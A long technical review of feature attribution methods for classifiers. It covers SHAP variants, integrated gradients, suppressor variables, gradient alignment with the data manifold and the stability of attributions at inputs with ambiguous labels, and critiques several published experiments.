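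Like the opposing scores in the corner bars, these scores mean that the height favors one disc and the horizontal position cancels that evidence. Whether they are a defect depends on which of the previous section's standards one applies. A trained model would add noise, but the noise wouldn't vary with the point's height as these scores do. Plotting TreeExplainer's scores against height would therefore help separate legitimate cancellation from errors in the fit.

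The size of the spread depends on the variant of SHAP. The original version of TreeExplainer fills in unknown features by following both branches of a split and weighting each by its share of the training points. For a single tree that reproduces the posterior of the corner bars, this gives scores of about −0.24 and +0.24 at the centre of the overlap, halfway between the conditional and interventional scores. The interventional version depends only on the function the model computes, as Filom notes in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, whereas the branch weights also depend on how the tree is built.

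### What the "scoring manifold" is

In the text, Merrill and colleagues say that GIG captures the structure of the scores. In the caption, they say that it reflects the ovals in the dataset better than TreeExplainer does. The axioms support only the first claim. If two datasets produce fitted functions that agree near the line, GIG returns the same credits for both, even if the data lie in different places. GIG can show the ovals only through what XGBoost has learned of them or through the choice of baselines.

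Merrill and colleagues report that the classifier's output increased as points moved away from the overlap. They must mean its absolute value, since the two ovals lie on opposite sides of zero. The true posterior instead jumps at the edge of the overlap and then stays constant. The gradual increase therefore comes from training, and GIG faithfully assigns credit for it.

The edges of the ovals also cause differences. A tree can only approximate a curved or slanted edge with steps parallel to the axes. Suppose a line crosses an edge at a right angle where the edge runs at 45 degrees, and the probability falls by 0.5. Merrill and colleagues would assign the credit for a smooth edge in the direction perpendicular to it, so each feature would get −0.25. In a single tree, the line crosses one side of a step, and one feature gets the full −0.5. A neighbouring line may cross the other side of the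 step and give everything to the other feature. Averaging fifty trees with different steps removes some of this effect, but the rest comes from the trees and not the ovals.

### The companion test with a nuisance feature

In the same paper, Merrill and colleagues tested GIG on the moons dataset, two crescents of points blurred by random noise. They used 20,000 points, 14,000 of them for training, and added a third feature in three versions: pure noise, an equal mixture of noise and the label, and the label itself. They trained an XGBoost model with 25 trees of depth 6 on each version. GIG gave the third feature no credit when it was noise, some credit when it was the mixture, and all the credit when it was the label.

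The last result is almost guaranteed, because a tree that can split on the label itself gains nothing by splitting on other features, and GIG gives no credit to features the model doesn't use. Interventional SHAP would give the same result, while conditional SHAP would also credit the two coordinates. The result for pure noise depends as much on XGBoost as on GIG, since the noise would have received credit if the trees had split on it.

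The test therefore shows that GIG follows what the model uses, at least when the differences are this large. It doesn't compare GIG with SHAP, and it has no region designed to have a posterior of one half, so it adds little evidence about ambiguous inputs.

### Later experiments

Ward and colleagues compared GIG with interventional SHAP on a new problem with uncertain labels. The class probability passes steeply through one half along a curve, rather than staying flat across a region of overlap. Near the centre of the plot, at (0.5, 0.5), the curve runs diagonally and both features matter equally. Further out, x₁ alone decides the class. The 600 training points, which also served as baselines, formed two elongated clouds along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The researchers then added points spread over the wider area, retrained an ensemble of trees and explained 20 inputs on the diagonal.

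With only the two clouds, both methods gave the features about equal credit. With 100 added points, interventional SHAP gave x₁ up to about twice as much credit as x₂, and with 200, up to six times as much. GIG's credits changed much less. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to interventional SHAP's paths, which pass through regions where the model has seen little data, while GIG's straight line stays closer to the clouds.

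But the model also learned something true from the added points. Under the exact class probabilities, changing x₁ alone from 0 to 1, starting at (0, 0), switches the class, while changing x₂ alone has no effect. Baseline Shapley therefore gives all the credit to x₁. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) meets the curve at (0.5, 0.5), where both features matter equally, so IG gives each about half. Both answers correctly describe the same function. GIG was more stable because it ignored the region the model was learning about. Ward and colleagues conclude that neither method is simply better, though they prefer the straight line when it is unclear which path makes sense.

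In *TreeIG*, Hentschel (2026) derived the rule for jumps in another way and released open-source code for it. He credits Merrill and colleagues for observing that an isolated jump should be attributed to the feature that crosses its threshold. He sees no canonical rule for simultaneous crossings, but considers an average over orders, close to the one in GIG, more principled than the other conventions.

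On a model of 2,930 house prices, Hentschel reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between TreeIG's and SHAP's measures of overall feature importance. Overall importance is an average over all the houses, so the two methods could still differ on a small group of inputs. Neither Hentschel nor Ward and colleagues repeated the ovals test. Hentschel's code supports XGBoost, so it would now be straightforward to repeat the test on the log-odds scale, stating the baselines and using the same model output for both methods.

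## Do attributions recover the shape of the data or only follow the fitted function?

The claim that GIG captured the two ovals could mean that the fitted function reflects the shape of the data, or that the attribution method uses the data directly, as SHAP does when it fills in unknown features. We can separate these possibilities by starting with a perfect classifier, so that poor training can't explain a mismatch between the attributions and the data.

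### What the gradient of a perfect classifier contains

As the first section showed, a perfect classifier's log-odds m(x) are the constant log(π₁/π₀) plus the difference between the log-densities of the two classes. Taking the gradient removes the constant:

∇m(x) = ∇log q₁(x) − ∇log q₀(x).

The gradient of a class's log-density points toward where inputs of that class become more common. In the two-Gaussian example, the slope of the log-density at x is 1 − x for class 1 and −1 − x for class 0. The difference is 2 everywhere, which is the slope of the log-odds.

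If both densities share a factor g, so that q₁ = g·r₁ and q₀ = g·r₀, then log g cancels in the difference log q₁ − log q₀. Even if g concentrates the inputs in rings or clumps, the gradient is the same as if g were constant. For example, if both densities grow like e^(3x₁) across the overlap, each log-density has a slope of 3 in x₁, but the log-odds have a slope of zero. A zero gradient of a perfect classifier therefore shows that the two densities change at the same relative rate at that point, but not what the rate is.

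SHAP scores can respond to the shared factor. In the corner bars, suppose half of each class lies in the overlap instead of a quarter. The posterior and its gradient stay the same at every input. But at the centre of the overlap, x₁ now favors class 0 by 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and the size of the conditional SHAP scores falls from 0.3 to 0.17. The function hasn't changed, so the drop comes entirely from the distribution that SHAP uses to fill in the unknown feature.

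### Suppressor variables

The identity concerns the joint densities of all features, so a feature can affect the log-odds even if its own distribution is the same in both classes. Suppose one microphone picks up a speaker and the traffic outside, and a second picks up only the traffic. The second recording contains nothing about the speaker, but subtracting it from the first makes the speaker easier to hear. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest version, in which x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, so the weights 1 and −1 recover the signal s exactly.

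For a version with an uncertain label, let the two classes be equally frequent and Gaussian, with centres (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). Both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each class. Since x₂ has the same distribution in both classes, it leaves the posterior at one half whatever its value. With a shared covariance matrix Σ and centres μ₁ and μ₀, the quadratic terms in the two log-densities cancel, and

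∇m = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) = (1, −0.8) / 0.36 = (2.78, −2.22).

So x₂ gets 80% as much weight as x₁, with the opposite sign. The log-odds equal 2.78(x₁ − 0.8x₂), where 0.8x₂ is the expected noise in x₁ given x₂. Subtracting it lowers the best achievable error rate from 31% to 20%.

The posterior is exactly one half at (0.8, 1). Given only x₁ = 0.8, the probability of class 1 would be 0.69. But with x₂ = 1, the noise alone would put x₁ at about 0.8, so the high value is no longer evidence for class 1. The table lists several methods' attributions at this point.

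| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the log-odds | 2.78 | −2.22 |
| IG on the log-odds, baseline (0, 0) | 2.22 | −2.22 |
| Interventional SHAP on the log-odds | 2.22 | −2.22 |
| Conditional SHAP on the log-odds | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Conditional SHAP on the probability | 0.095 | −0.095 |

Haufe et al. pointed out this problem in 2014 with small examples of linear models. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for a range of methods on a problem like the one above. They count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class. By that standard x₂ should get zero, but gradients, LIME, IG and both versions of SHAP gave it a nonzero score. So did permutation importance, which measures how much a model's performance drops when a feature's values are shuffled. *Explainable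 AI needs formalization* (2024) calls such methods "suppressor attributors".

Wilming and colleagues give a formula for IG with squared features that doesn't follow from IG's definition. On a linear function, IG multiplies each weight by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values, so x₂ gets zero attribution if those values are equal. Their conclusion holds for all other baselines.

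Ranking the features doesn't help either, because a suppressor can have the larger weight. The ratio of x₂'s weight to x₁'s is the correlation times the ratio of the noise level in x₁ to that in x₂. If the noise in x₁ had a standard deviation of 3 and the noise in x₂ still had a standard deviation of 1, the weight of x₂ would be 2.4 times that of x₁. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret.

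The methods that gave the suppressor zero all used the correlations in the training data. Haufe et al. proposed one of them, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. With the within-class covariance, the weights (2.78, −2.22) become (1, 0), the difference between the class centres. Conditional SHAP also uses the correlations but still credits x₂, so using them doesn't guarantee that the suppressor gets zero.

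I don't think that credit is an error in the methods, because the best classifier does use x₂, and without it the error rate would go back up to 31%. But it would be wrong to conclude that x₂ differs between the classes. A doctor who did so might look for a link between x₂ and a disease where none exists. The definition of importance can also miss interactions. If the class is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone is associated with the class, so neither would count as important, although together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues call their definition tentative and leave interactions to future work.

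### Do the gradients lie on a "signal manifold"?

The gradients of ordinary image classifiers often look like noise, while those of robust classifiers, which react less to small perturbations, tend to resemble the object in the picture. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) tried to explain this difference. They divide an image into a signal, such as a cat or a dog, and a distractor, such as the background. The signal is the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves the remaining pixels with the same distribution in every class. They prove that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold, so they have no component along the distractor.

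The proof uses the density identity for any number of classes,

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log qᵢ(x) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log qⱼ(x).

Every term on the right is tangent to the data manifold, the surface that holds the images, so the gradient is too. Srinivas and colleagues then argue that the distractor part of ∇log qⱼ is the same for every class. Since the class probabilities sum to one, the distractor parts cancel.

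The suppressor example contradicts the theorem in this form. By the paper's definition, x₂ is the distractor because it has the same distribution in both classes, but the gradient along it is −2.22. The error is the claim that the distractor parts of ∇log q are equal in both classes. The x₂ part is (0.8(x₁ − 0.5) − x₂)/0.36 in class 1 and (0.8(x₁ + 0.5) − x₂)/0.36 in class 0. Such parts are equal only if the distractor is independent of the class given the signal. Under that stronger condition, the distractor contributes the same factor to every class density, and the factor cancels as g did above.

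One of their experiments satisfies the stronger condition. They placed the letter A at random above or below a handwritten digit, so the letter gives no extra information about the digit. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

In a flat overlap the theorem holds trivially, because the gradient is zero and the zero vector is tangent to every surface. Srinivas and colleagues measure misalignment as the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part divided by the squared length of the whole gradient, which here is zero divided by zero. One can compute the ratio for a trained network, but it describes only noise and smoothing.

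Their main experiments compared the gradients of networks with ∇log q, as estimated by a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. The similarity rose with robustness up to a point, then fell as the networks lost accuracy. These results also need some care, because the experiments used ∇log q as a substitute for the gradient of the Bayes classifier on the grounds that both are tangent to the same manifold. The Bayes gradient is a difference between gradients of this kind, so it can be zero where each of them is large.

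For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the gradients of all class scores before the softmax were added up. Lerma and Lucas pointed out that adding the same function to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Such a function would affect the summed gradients, so the sum could resemble the data for reasons unrelated to how the network tells the classes apart.

### Alignment with the data manifold

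If the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, they determine the log-odds only on that surface. Suppose two features are always equal, and the log-odds at (t, t) are 2t. The functions 2x₁, 2x₂ and 12x₁ − 10x₂ all fit this perfectly. Their gradients are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (12, −10), so each function gives the features different attributions. But if we project each gradient onto the line that holds the data, we get (1, 1) every time. The data determine this projection, while the component perpendicular to the line depends on the training algorithm.

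In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) proposed that attributions are more structured and explanatory the more they lie in the tangent space, the set of directions along the surface. They measured this by dividing the length of an attribution's projection onto the tangent space by the attribution's total length.

To know the tangent space exactly, they generated each 1,024-pixel image of a digit from ten numbers, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The directions in which the image changes as the ten numbers vary span the tangent space. A random direction would have about √(10/1024), or 0.1, of its length in that space.

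| Attribution on the generated digits | Mean fraction in tangent space |
|---|---|
| Random direction | about 0.1 |
| Gradient, standard network | 0.31 |
| Input × gradient, standard network | 0.40 |
| Gradient, adversarially trained network | 0.68 |

Bordt and colleagues found that input × gradient (each pixel multiplied by its gradient), integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were all better aligned with the shape of the data than the plain gradient was on each of six datasets.

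They also asked people to compare attributions without telling them what the images were. When shown the tangent part of an attribution and the part orthogonal to it, people judged the tangent part more structured 580 times and the orthogonal part never. This is weaker evidence than the next two comparisons, because any direction looks structured after projection onto a space of digit-like changes. When shown two attributions for the same digit, people judged the one with the larger tangent fraction more structured, 315 times to 143. On CIFAR-10, they judged that input × gradient highlighted the object better than the plain gradient, 217 times to 36.

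High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a classifier's gradients align with the tangent space of the data. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier can make no errors on new data and still have gradients orthogonal to that space at nearly half of the inputs. During training on the digits, the network's gradients were at first no better aligned than random directions. Alignment improved quickly, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely.

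They call alignment with the tangent space necessary for an explanation but not sufficient, since a random direction within that space is perfectly aligned and has no connection to the model. Alignment is clearly not sufficient, but it is harder to accept that it is necessary. If a network reacts strongly to a pattern that never occurs in natural images, a gradient pointing toward that pattern describes the network correctly, and an engineer looking for weaknesses would want to see it. The published workshop version makes the more modest claim that aligned attributions agree better with human perception, which fits the evidence from the comparisons.

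The most relevant result for ambiguous inputs comes from a side experiment in which Bordt and colleagues trained a network on random labels. Random labels make every class equally likely at every input, so the classes overlap completely and the gradient of the true posterior is zero everywhere. They report that the network still learned some properties of the data manifold.

One possible explanation for this comes from linear models, where, as Srinivas and colleagues note, a penalty on large weights makes the weight vector a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the inputs lie on the line x₁ = x₂, the weights are therefore a multiple of (1, 1) whatever the labels are. If the labels are random, chance determines only the sign and size of that multiple. A gradient in a flat overlap can therefore look meaningful because it follows the shape of the data, even though which class it points toward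 is due to chance.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers often frame the dispute over the two versions of SHAP in these terms. Chen and colleagues called interventional SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data", and tested each in the application they intended it for.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by one version or the other, and set the features to their average values in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This had to happen because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its weight times its distance from its average, which is exactly how much the log-odds change when the feature is set to that average.

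The second test used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 of those genes plus noise. The fitted model was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than interventional SHAP did.

But interventional SHAP did about as well as conditional SHAP when an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, replaced the Lasso. The estimates for conditional SHAP took six hours, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. The advantage of conditional SHAP in this test therefore came largely from compensating for the Lasso's arbitrary choice among correlated genes.

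Conditional SHAP scores are "true to the data" only to the extent that the fitted function f is accurate. If f is the exact posterior, the averages used to compute the scores are posteriors given only the known features, and the scores depend only on the data. If f is wrong, so are the averages. In the extreme case, a model that outputs one half for every input gets scores of zero everywhere, however much evidence the features contain. How well the scores at an ambiguous input describe the data therefore depends on how accurate f is at the other inputs that enter the averages.

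Even with a perfect model, researchers disagree about what it should mean for an attribution to be true to the data. Chen and colleagues want to spread credit over correlated features that are informative about the outcome, while Wilming and colleagues want to give no credit to a feature that has no association with the outcome. Conditional SHAP fails the second standard in the suppressor example because it gives credit to x₂, which is correlated with x₁ and changes what x₁ indicates about the outcome.

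Conditional SHAP can credit features the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues objected to this, but it can also be useful. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality from four features of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received credit because it was correlated with the other features. They see this as a possible way to detect a model that relies indirectly on a protected characteristic.

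*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which is to set a feature to its value by intervention and let the effects spread to the features it causes. If a hidden common cause explains the correlation between features, the scores are the same as in interventional SHAP. This is the case for the two microphones, where changing the second recording doesn't change the first, so x₂ would keep its full score of −2.22. If one feature influences the next, the scores generally differ. It is rarely possible to tell from a classifier's training data which case applies.

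*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the dispute between the conditional and interventional versions ongoing and points out that the conditional version requires difficult estimates of how the features depend on one another. The names of the two versions are also used inconsistently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites Aas et al. and Frye et al. for the interventional version, while Chen and colleagues list both as conditional.

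### Does the explanation narrow down the function?

All of these arguments assume that an attribution at one input lets us infer something. Günther and colleagues propose a criterion of informativeness that tests this assumption for inferences about the function. They call an explanation trivial if it rules out none of the functions that give the same prediction at x. An explanation is informative only if ruling out functions also lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels.

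Any explanation that can be computed without the model is trivial by this definition. One of their examples is the direction in which the data near x vary most. That direction might be perfectly tangent to the data manifold and informative about the data, but it would be the same for every model. Bordt and colleagues found a related problem with a common benchmark, which removes the pixels rated most important, retrains the network and measures the loss of accuracy. On their generated digits, the tangent space alone ranked pixels better than any of the attribution methods. A method can therefore score well on such a benchmark using only information about the data.

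Decision trees fail in the opposite way. A tree's output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. Günther and colleagues show that, for trees of depth 3, a zero gradient at an input x rules out only trees with a threshold exactly at x, which leaves the complexity of the set of possible trees unchanged. A zero gradient from a tree is therefore no evidence that the input lies in a flat overlap. The same paper proves that SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if we know the tree is shallow.

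One proposed remedy is to state that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. At an ambiguous input, a developer could report that the gradient stays below 0.01 everywhere within a distance of 0.3. This would rule out a steep crossing and an isolated point of zero slope in the fitted function. The developer would still need labelled data to check whether the posterior is also flat there.

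### What newer tests measure

Recent evaluations often compare attributions with something other than the posterior. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) proposes Geodesic IG, which is different from the GIG in the ovals test. Geodesic IG replaces the straight path of integrated gradients with one that avoids steep parts of the fitted function. In low dimensions, it links each sampled point to its nearest neighbours, gives a link a high weight if the gradient along it is large, and finds the path from the baseline to the input with the lowest total weight.

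The test used 10,000 points from two half-moons, with random noise that ranged from 0.05 to 0.65. More noise makes the moons overlap more, so the experiment could have tested attributions under growing ambiguity. Points were ranked by the sum of their absolute attributions. The score, called purity, is the share of the top half that the network assigns to the upper moon. A random ranking gives 0.5. The baseline for the attributions is a point where the network's output for the upper moon is close to zero.

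Purity measures agreement with the network's predicted classes, so it can be perfect even if noise makes the network wrong about many points. It also doesn't check which feature the output is attributed to. If a method attributed the entire change in output to the horizontal coordinate and none to the vertical one, the ranking would follow the network's output, and purity would be 1 as long as the network assigned half of the points to each moon. The ambiguous points have intermediate outputs, so they would fall near the cut-off between the two halves of the ranking.

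Purity falls mainly because of cancellation, where one feature gets a large positive score and the other a large negative one. Salek and Enguehard regard this as a defect. They propose an axiom that the absolute scores must sum to the absolute change in output, and state a theorem that a path satisfies it if and only if the path is a geodesic, the shortest path under the chosen metric.

The suppressor example also contradicts this theorem. For a linear function, each feature's score is its weight times the distance it has moved, whatever the path. From (0, 0) to (0.8, 1), the scores are 2.22 and −2.22, and their absolute values sum to 4.44, although the log-odds are zero at both ends. The straight line between the two points is a geodesic, since the log-odds stay at zero along it. For an ambiguous input compared with a neutral baseline, the axiom would require every score to be zero, which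 would hide any conflict between the features.

Katakam's 2026 benchmark for AGOP-IxG has a different limitation. It has a true rule to compare the attributions with, but it scores only correctly classified points. This leaves out 8% to 16% of the new data, and the excluded points aren't a random sample.

The filter keeps 95% of the points where one class has a posterior of 0.95 and the network predicts it, but only half of the points where two classes are equally likely. Which half it keeps depends on the randomly drawn labels, so it can keep one of two identical inputs with identical attributions and drop the other. The benchmark therefore gives too little weight to the inputs where the label is most uncertain, and a good average score is little evidence that the attributions are good for those inputs.

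With real data, there is usually no known rule. Amoroso et al. (2026) used two metrics on the same brain data and fitted a separate classifier for each. The classifiers had nearly identical AUCs, 0.825 and 0.826, but their importance rankings differed. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random member of one class than to a random member of the other.)

Both rankings could be right, since two metrics can capture different aspects of the same brains. But each ranking was computed from its own fitted classifier, not directly from the data, and the AUCs are no basis for preferring one over the other. Classifiers with equal AUCs can still disagree about individual people, especially those with predicted probabilities near one half. Refitting each classifier on resampled data would show whether the rankings differ more between the metrics than between two fits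 using the same metric.

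## Are attributions less stable for ambiguous inputs?

Attributions for the same input can change when the classifier is refit, when the explanation method draws new random samples, when the training set gains a few points, or when someone chooses another kind of model. These causes have different remedies. Drawing more samples, for example, reduces the noise in an estimate but can't make two models agree. So when a study links ambiguity to unstable attributions, it matters what the researchers changed and held fixed.

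### Explaining the same model again

Exact Shapley values are slow to compute, so general-purpose software usually estimates them. It fills in the unknown features from a limited number of background points, usually a random sample of the training data. When there are many features, it also tries only some of the possible sets of known features.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations vary from run to run when the model stays the same. They used four datasets with 8 to 16 features and five kinds of model. They explained each test input five times, each time with a fresh sample of 100 background points, and compared the ten pairs of runs. Their random baseline for differences in ranking consisted of pairs of randomly perturbed copies of one ranking. Each additional pair of features in the wrong order multiplies a copy's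 probability by 0.3 to 0.5, so the baseline rankings are moderately shuffled rather than completely random.

The scores changed little, but the rankings often changed. With FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, the set of the three highest-ranked features differed in 24% to 49% of the pairs, depending on the dataset. The disagreement was greatest on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom became seriously late with payments. Even the top feature differed in 43% of the pairs on that dataset. Using 1,600 background points instead of 100 reduced the disagreement over the top three from 49% to 19% of the pairs. On a small diabetes dataset, the disagreement practically disappeared when all 313 training points served as background.

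Hwang and colleagues compared inputs with predicted probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 to inputs with probabilities of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Explanations were generally less stable for the uncertain predictions. But the rankings for confident predictions also varied nearly as much as the random baseline, or more, and for several models on Give Me Some Credit they varied more than the rankings for uncertain predictions. The paper reports these results only as plots, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

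Earlier work had found that some inputs have more of this noise than others. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, ran LIME repeatedly on 1,000 inputs from each of two datasets. The distribution of variation between runs had two peaks, one near zero. In a test of a method for finding stable inputs, about 69% of cases in a diabetes dataset had almost no variation, compared with 28% in a synthetic dataset with 100 features.

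### Small gaps between scores

Hwang and colleagues suggest that feature rankings change when the scores are close together, because a small error can then swap two features. In one of their examples, the model gave a loan applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. The four highest median scores over five runs were 0.055, 0.050, 0.042 and 0.038, while the score for the credit amount alone ranged from 0.018 to 0.088. No feature was among the top three in more than three of the five runs. Hwang and colleagues call their results consistent with this account, but they did not measure the gaps between scores within individual explanations.

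The corner bars support this. Suppose the model is the exact posterior and we estimate interventional SHAP at (0.5, 0.5) from 100 background points. The score of x₁ equals minus half the share of background points with x₁ above 1, and the score of x₂ equals half the share with x₂ above 1. Both shares are 3/8 in the population and have a standard error of 0.05 in the sample. The scores are therefore about −0.19 and +0.19, each with a standard error of about 0.02. Their signs are stable, but which is larger in absolute value depends on the background sample, so two runs give different top features almost half the time.

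If we lengthen the horizontal bar from 4 to 7 and raise the frequency of class 1 to 7/11 to keep the posterior in the overlap at one half, the true scores become −0.27 and +0.14, and two runs disagree about the top feature less than 1% of the time. The label is as ambiguous as before, so the difference in stability comes entirely from the gap between the scores. At the centre of the offset squares, both true scores are zero, so every run ranks the features by noise alone, with a standard error of about 0.03.

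Small gaps could also explain the reversed order on Give Me Some Credit. SHAP scores sum to the model's output minus its average output, which would be about 0.07 for a well-calibrated model. A prediction of 0.03 is confident but close to that average, so its scores sum to −0.04 and may all be tiny. The scores for a prediction of 0.5 sum to 0.43, so at least one of the ten features must score 0.04 or more. In a balanced dataset, the predictions close to the average are instead those near 0.5. This doesn't prove that class imbalance causes the reversal, because large scores can cancel to a small sum, and Hwang and colleagues don't claim that it does. Grouping the inputs by how far their predictions are from the average output, instead of from 0.5, would be one way to check.

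### Adding a few training points

In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep a tree's splits fixed and ask how far its SHAP scores could move if a few points with unknown labels joined its leaves, which gives an interval for each score. They tested random forests of 100 trees with two added points. For each test input, they compared the average width of the intervals with the difference between the two predicted class probabilities, which is zero when both are one half. The intervals tended to be wider when this difference was smaller, with rank correlations of −0.74 for diabetes, −0.46 for breast cancer, −0.65 for radar signals and −0.72 for mortality.

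The arithmetic of a leaf gives no reason to think that mixed labels make explanations fragile. If n of the N training points in a leaf belong to class 1, the leaf outputs n/N. After m points with unknown labels join it, the output is between n/(N + m) and (n + m)/(N + m). The width of this range is m/(N + m), which doesn't depend on n. The table shows the effect of adding two points.

| Class 1 points in the leaf | Possible outputs | Width in probability | Width in log-odds |
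|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 0.481 to 0.519 | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.865 to 0.904 | 0.038 | 0.38 |
| 50 of 50 | 0.962 to 1 | 0.038 | infinite |
| 5 of 10 | 0.417 to 0.583 | 0.167 | 0.67 |

When leaves are the same size, an even mix of classes does not affect the output's stability on the probability scale, which Zhu and colleagues use, but makes it more stable on the log-odds scale.

The same is true of the SHAP scores. With fixed splits, the score of feature i is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs, φᵢ = Σ aᵢₗwₗ, where wₗ is the output of leaf l. The weights aᵢₗ depend on the tree, the input and the background data, but not on the labels in the leaves. If we know that mₗ new points land in leaf l, the interval for the score has width Σ |aᵢₗ| mₗ/(Nₗ + mₗ), which again doesn't depend on the class mix.

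The published intervals differ somewhat because the worst placement of the new points can be different for the lower and upper ends. The class mix then affects the width, but in the opposite direction. For given leaf sizes and weights, the interval is narrowest when every leaf is evenly mixed, because the same placement is then worst for both ends. For example, in a tree with one split and two leaves of 50 points, each covering half the population, adding two points gives the feature's score an interval 0.020 wide if both leaves are evenly mixed and 0.038 wide if both contain only class 1.

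The correlations must therefore have another cause, and leaf size is the most obvious candidate. A tree stops splitting a group of points once it is pure, but may keep splitting a mixed group until it reaches the minimum leaf size, which Zhu and colleagues chose from 5, 10 and 20, so mixed regions tend to have small leaves. Adding two points can change the output of a 5-point leaf by 0.29, but that of a 100-point leaf by only 0.02. The weights may also contribute, because when a prediction depends on many features, more of them have intervals with a positive width, which raises the average. Comparing inputs that fall in leaves of similar size would show how much of the correlation remains.

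Ambiguity could still make attributions less stable when real data arrive, since a leaf's ordinary sampling error is largest for an even mix of classes. The intervals don't measure this, because they allow for every possible labelling of the new points, however unlikely.

A feature's rank can be stable even when the interval around its score is wide. In a decision tree for diabetes, one patient's glucose level had a score of 0.357, with an interval from 0.334 to 0.365, and was clearly the top feature, since the next-highest score was 0.108. Another patient's glucose level had a score of 0.137 (in absolute value) and a narrower interval, from 0.133 to 0.141, but that interval overlapped the one for body mass index.

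### Training the same kind of model again

Zhu and colleagues also checked their intervals by retraining each model on 100 random resamples of the training data and recording the range of every SHAP score. Features with wider intervals tended to have wider ranges, with a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests and 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees.

The paper computes these correlations across the features of each input, then averages them over inputs. They show that the intervals identify the features whose scores vary most, but not that they identify the inputs whose explanations vary most. To test whether attributions are less stable for ambiguous inputs, the paper would have to correlate the ranges with the predicted probability across inputs, which it doesn't do.

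Retraining a neural network on identical data can also change the scores. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three causes: the random starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They trained 100 networks for each setting on three tabular and two image datasets, and compared explanations from four attribution methods, including gradients and IG. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally led to the least agreement on which features were most important. On the images, the effects of the three causes differed less.

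Hwang and colleagues compared how much explanations changed after retraining the model and after resampling the background data. Retraining generally changed them more on the two smaller datasets, which had fewer than 1,000 rows each, while resampling generally had the larger effect on the two datasets with about 45,000 rows each. Which has the larger effect therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the model.

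Apicella and colleagues compare explanations only when two networks predict the same class. This is sensible for studying different reasons for the same prediction, but it removes many comparisons at ambiguous inputs. Suppose the log-odds at an input vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.4. Two networks then predict the same class half the time if the mean is 0, and 99% of the time if it is 1. An average over the remaining pairs gives less weight to the most ambiguous inputs. The excluded pairs may well also be the ones whose explanations differ most.

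### Choosing another kind of model

The study with the most datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026), uses a stricter filter. It trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, with three random seeds, and compared SHAP scores only for test inputs where all five models predicted the same class. On average, 68.3% of test inputs passed this filter, which gave 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models.

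The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of these comparisons. The study calls this share the "lottery rate", because the explanation a person receives in such cases depends heavily on which model an organisation happened to choose. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree ensembles and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression.

A second experiment, on 20 datasets, used the same training data for all models. The lottery rate was 61.9% between XGBoost and logistic regression. It was zero between two XGBoost models with different seeds, whose explanations agreed perfectly. Thackshanaramana B concludes that retraining noise explains none of the gap. However, XGBoost draws no random subsamples by default, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. In another comparison, two neural networks had a lottery rate of 34.4%, so retraining can have a large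 effect.

The gap between trees and logistic regression may also have more than one cause. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP, the general estimation method, for the regression. These methods can fill in unknown features differently, and with common settings they may explain outputs on different scales. A fair comparison would use one method and one scale for all models.

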